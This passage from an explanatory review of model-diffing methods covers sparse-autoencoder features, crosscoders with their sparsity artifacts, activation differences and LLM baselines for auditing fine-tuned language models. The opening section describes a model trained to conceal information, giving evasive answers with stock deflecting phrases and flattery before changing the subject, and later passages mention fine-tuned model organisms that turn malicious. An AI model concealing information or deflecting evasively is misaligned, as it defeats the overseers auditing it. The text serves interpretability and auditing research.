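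The count may be slightly off, because one of the five examples listed as significant has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the stated threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. A bigger concern is that the features could reflect how evasive answers are worded, since the model was processing prepared responses. One feature responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question followed by a change of subject.

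A comparison with the original Llama partly supports this explanation. The praise feature's difference was half as large in the original, even though that model had never learned to hide anything. Another feature showed almost no difference in the original, so the extra training must have changed how the model represents the responses. Nobody steered with or ablated any of the features, so their effect on concealment is unknown.

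The effect vanished when the analyst averaged over whole conversations instead of the final responses. Both responses in a pair follow the same earlier text, which adds nothing to the difference between them. If the response makes up a tenth of the conversation, including the earlier text shrinks the average difference to about a tenth of its original size.

The statistical test may have made this worse. The write-up describes a paired test, which would remove most of the variation between prompts, but the published code uses an unpaired one. With an unpaired test on whole conversations, variation between prompts could easily hide the smaller difference between responses. An auditor with paired responses should average over the response tokens only and compare the responses within each pair.

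### Crosscoders and false exclusives

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which avoids applying a dictionary trained on one model to the other. In the usual design, each feature has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If a feature helps to reconstruct only one model's activations, its decoder vector for the other model should shrink to zero.

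Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They ranked feature $j$ by the lengths of its two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

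A score of 1 means the feature belongs only to the chat model, 0 means it belongs only to the base model, and 0.5 means equal lengths. Minder and colleagues counted features scoring above 0.9 as exclusive to the chat model.

The original crosscoders had a sparsity penalty that makes some shared features look exclusive. For each token, the penalty is the feature's activation times the sum of its two lengths, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 4 to the chat model and 1 to the base model whenever it is active. Its true score is 0.875. To reconstruct a contribution of length $A$ with one of length $r$, training minimises

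$$(A-r)^2 + \lambda r$$

The best value is $r = A - \lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 2$, the lengths become 3 and 0, and the score rises to 1. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

A shared concept can also split into two features, one for each model. If both have the same activation as the original feature, the total penalty stays the same, so training doesn't favor the shared version. The auditor would then see a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the same concept with a separate feature.

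To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly exclusive chat feature could help reconstruct the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the older crosscoder had marked as exclusive failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that shares its limit on active features across a batch of examples. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, and splitting a concept between two features takes up two places under the limit instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder marked as exclusive passed the test.

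The new crosscoder's ranking was also better at identifying features that cause the chat model to behave differently from the base model. Minder and colleagues added features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They measured how much this narrowed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions near the start of its replies. Of the 3,176 highest-ranked features in the new crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. In the older crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

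Even the better crosscoder leaves out much of the difference between the models. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap near the start of replies, but only 59% over whole replies. About 40% of its chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The score also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model now uses on different texts.

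Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a block of features for each model that the other model cannot use. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B this way revealed a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A comparison of two other models revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals, a behaviour the researchers had not known to look for. Steering with each of these features changed the behaviour it was expected to control.

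Most of the features in the reserved blocks did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore searched the labels for worrying subjects and tested the matching features by steering. Anthropic warns that one such comparison can produce thousands of unique features, so the auditor needs a second ranking to decide which to read.

The results also varied between training runs. In five crosscoders with different seeds or block sizes, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan only two or three times. In early experiments, the method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the comparison an auditor most often wants.

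### Comparisons without a dictionary

The auditor may not need features when the training was narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's. It averages the difference across 10,000 unrelated web texts at each of the first five token positions, then finds words associated with the result and steers with it. The words included "cat" and "kitty" for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice.

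The study covers 33 model organisms. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The paper suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed it. Any difference method may therefore look better on narrowly trained model organisms than on a model with normal, varied training.

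This weakens the case that the persona study needed a dictionary, although the two methods give somewhat different information. The average difference mainly shows the subject of the training data, which Wang and colleagues already knew. The features they found suggested why training on bad advice about cars would lead to malicious answers on other subjects.

An auditor can also compare what two models write. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) runs both models' replies through a third model that has a sparse autoencoder, then ranks features by the difference between the shares of each model's replies that activate them. This method found larger differences at lower cost than two methods in which language models compared the replies directly.

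An improved language-model baseline removed most of that advantage. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, grouped similar ones, and summarised each group. They compared this with an adapted version of the feature method, using 1,000 real user prompts to find differences and 500 others to test them. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the baseline's descriptions were more general. For example, the baseline identified that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, while the feature method identified more pipe and hyphen characters.

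The features and the baseline both revealed harmful advice in a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips, but only the baseline revealed that the model's replies had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Features that respond to particular words or subjects may have no obvious way to represent the length of a reply.

Neither method revealed that one of the Gemma models of Cywiński and colleagues assumed its user was female, because the model never stated this assumption in its replies to the test prompts. Both methods use only the replies, so this result is not evidence against comparing features inside the two models.
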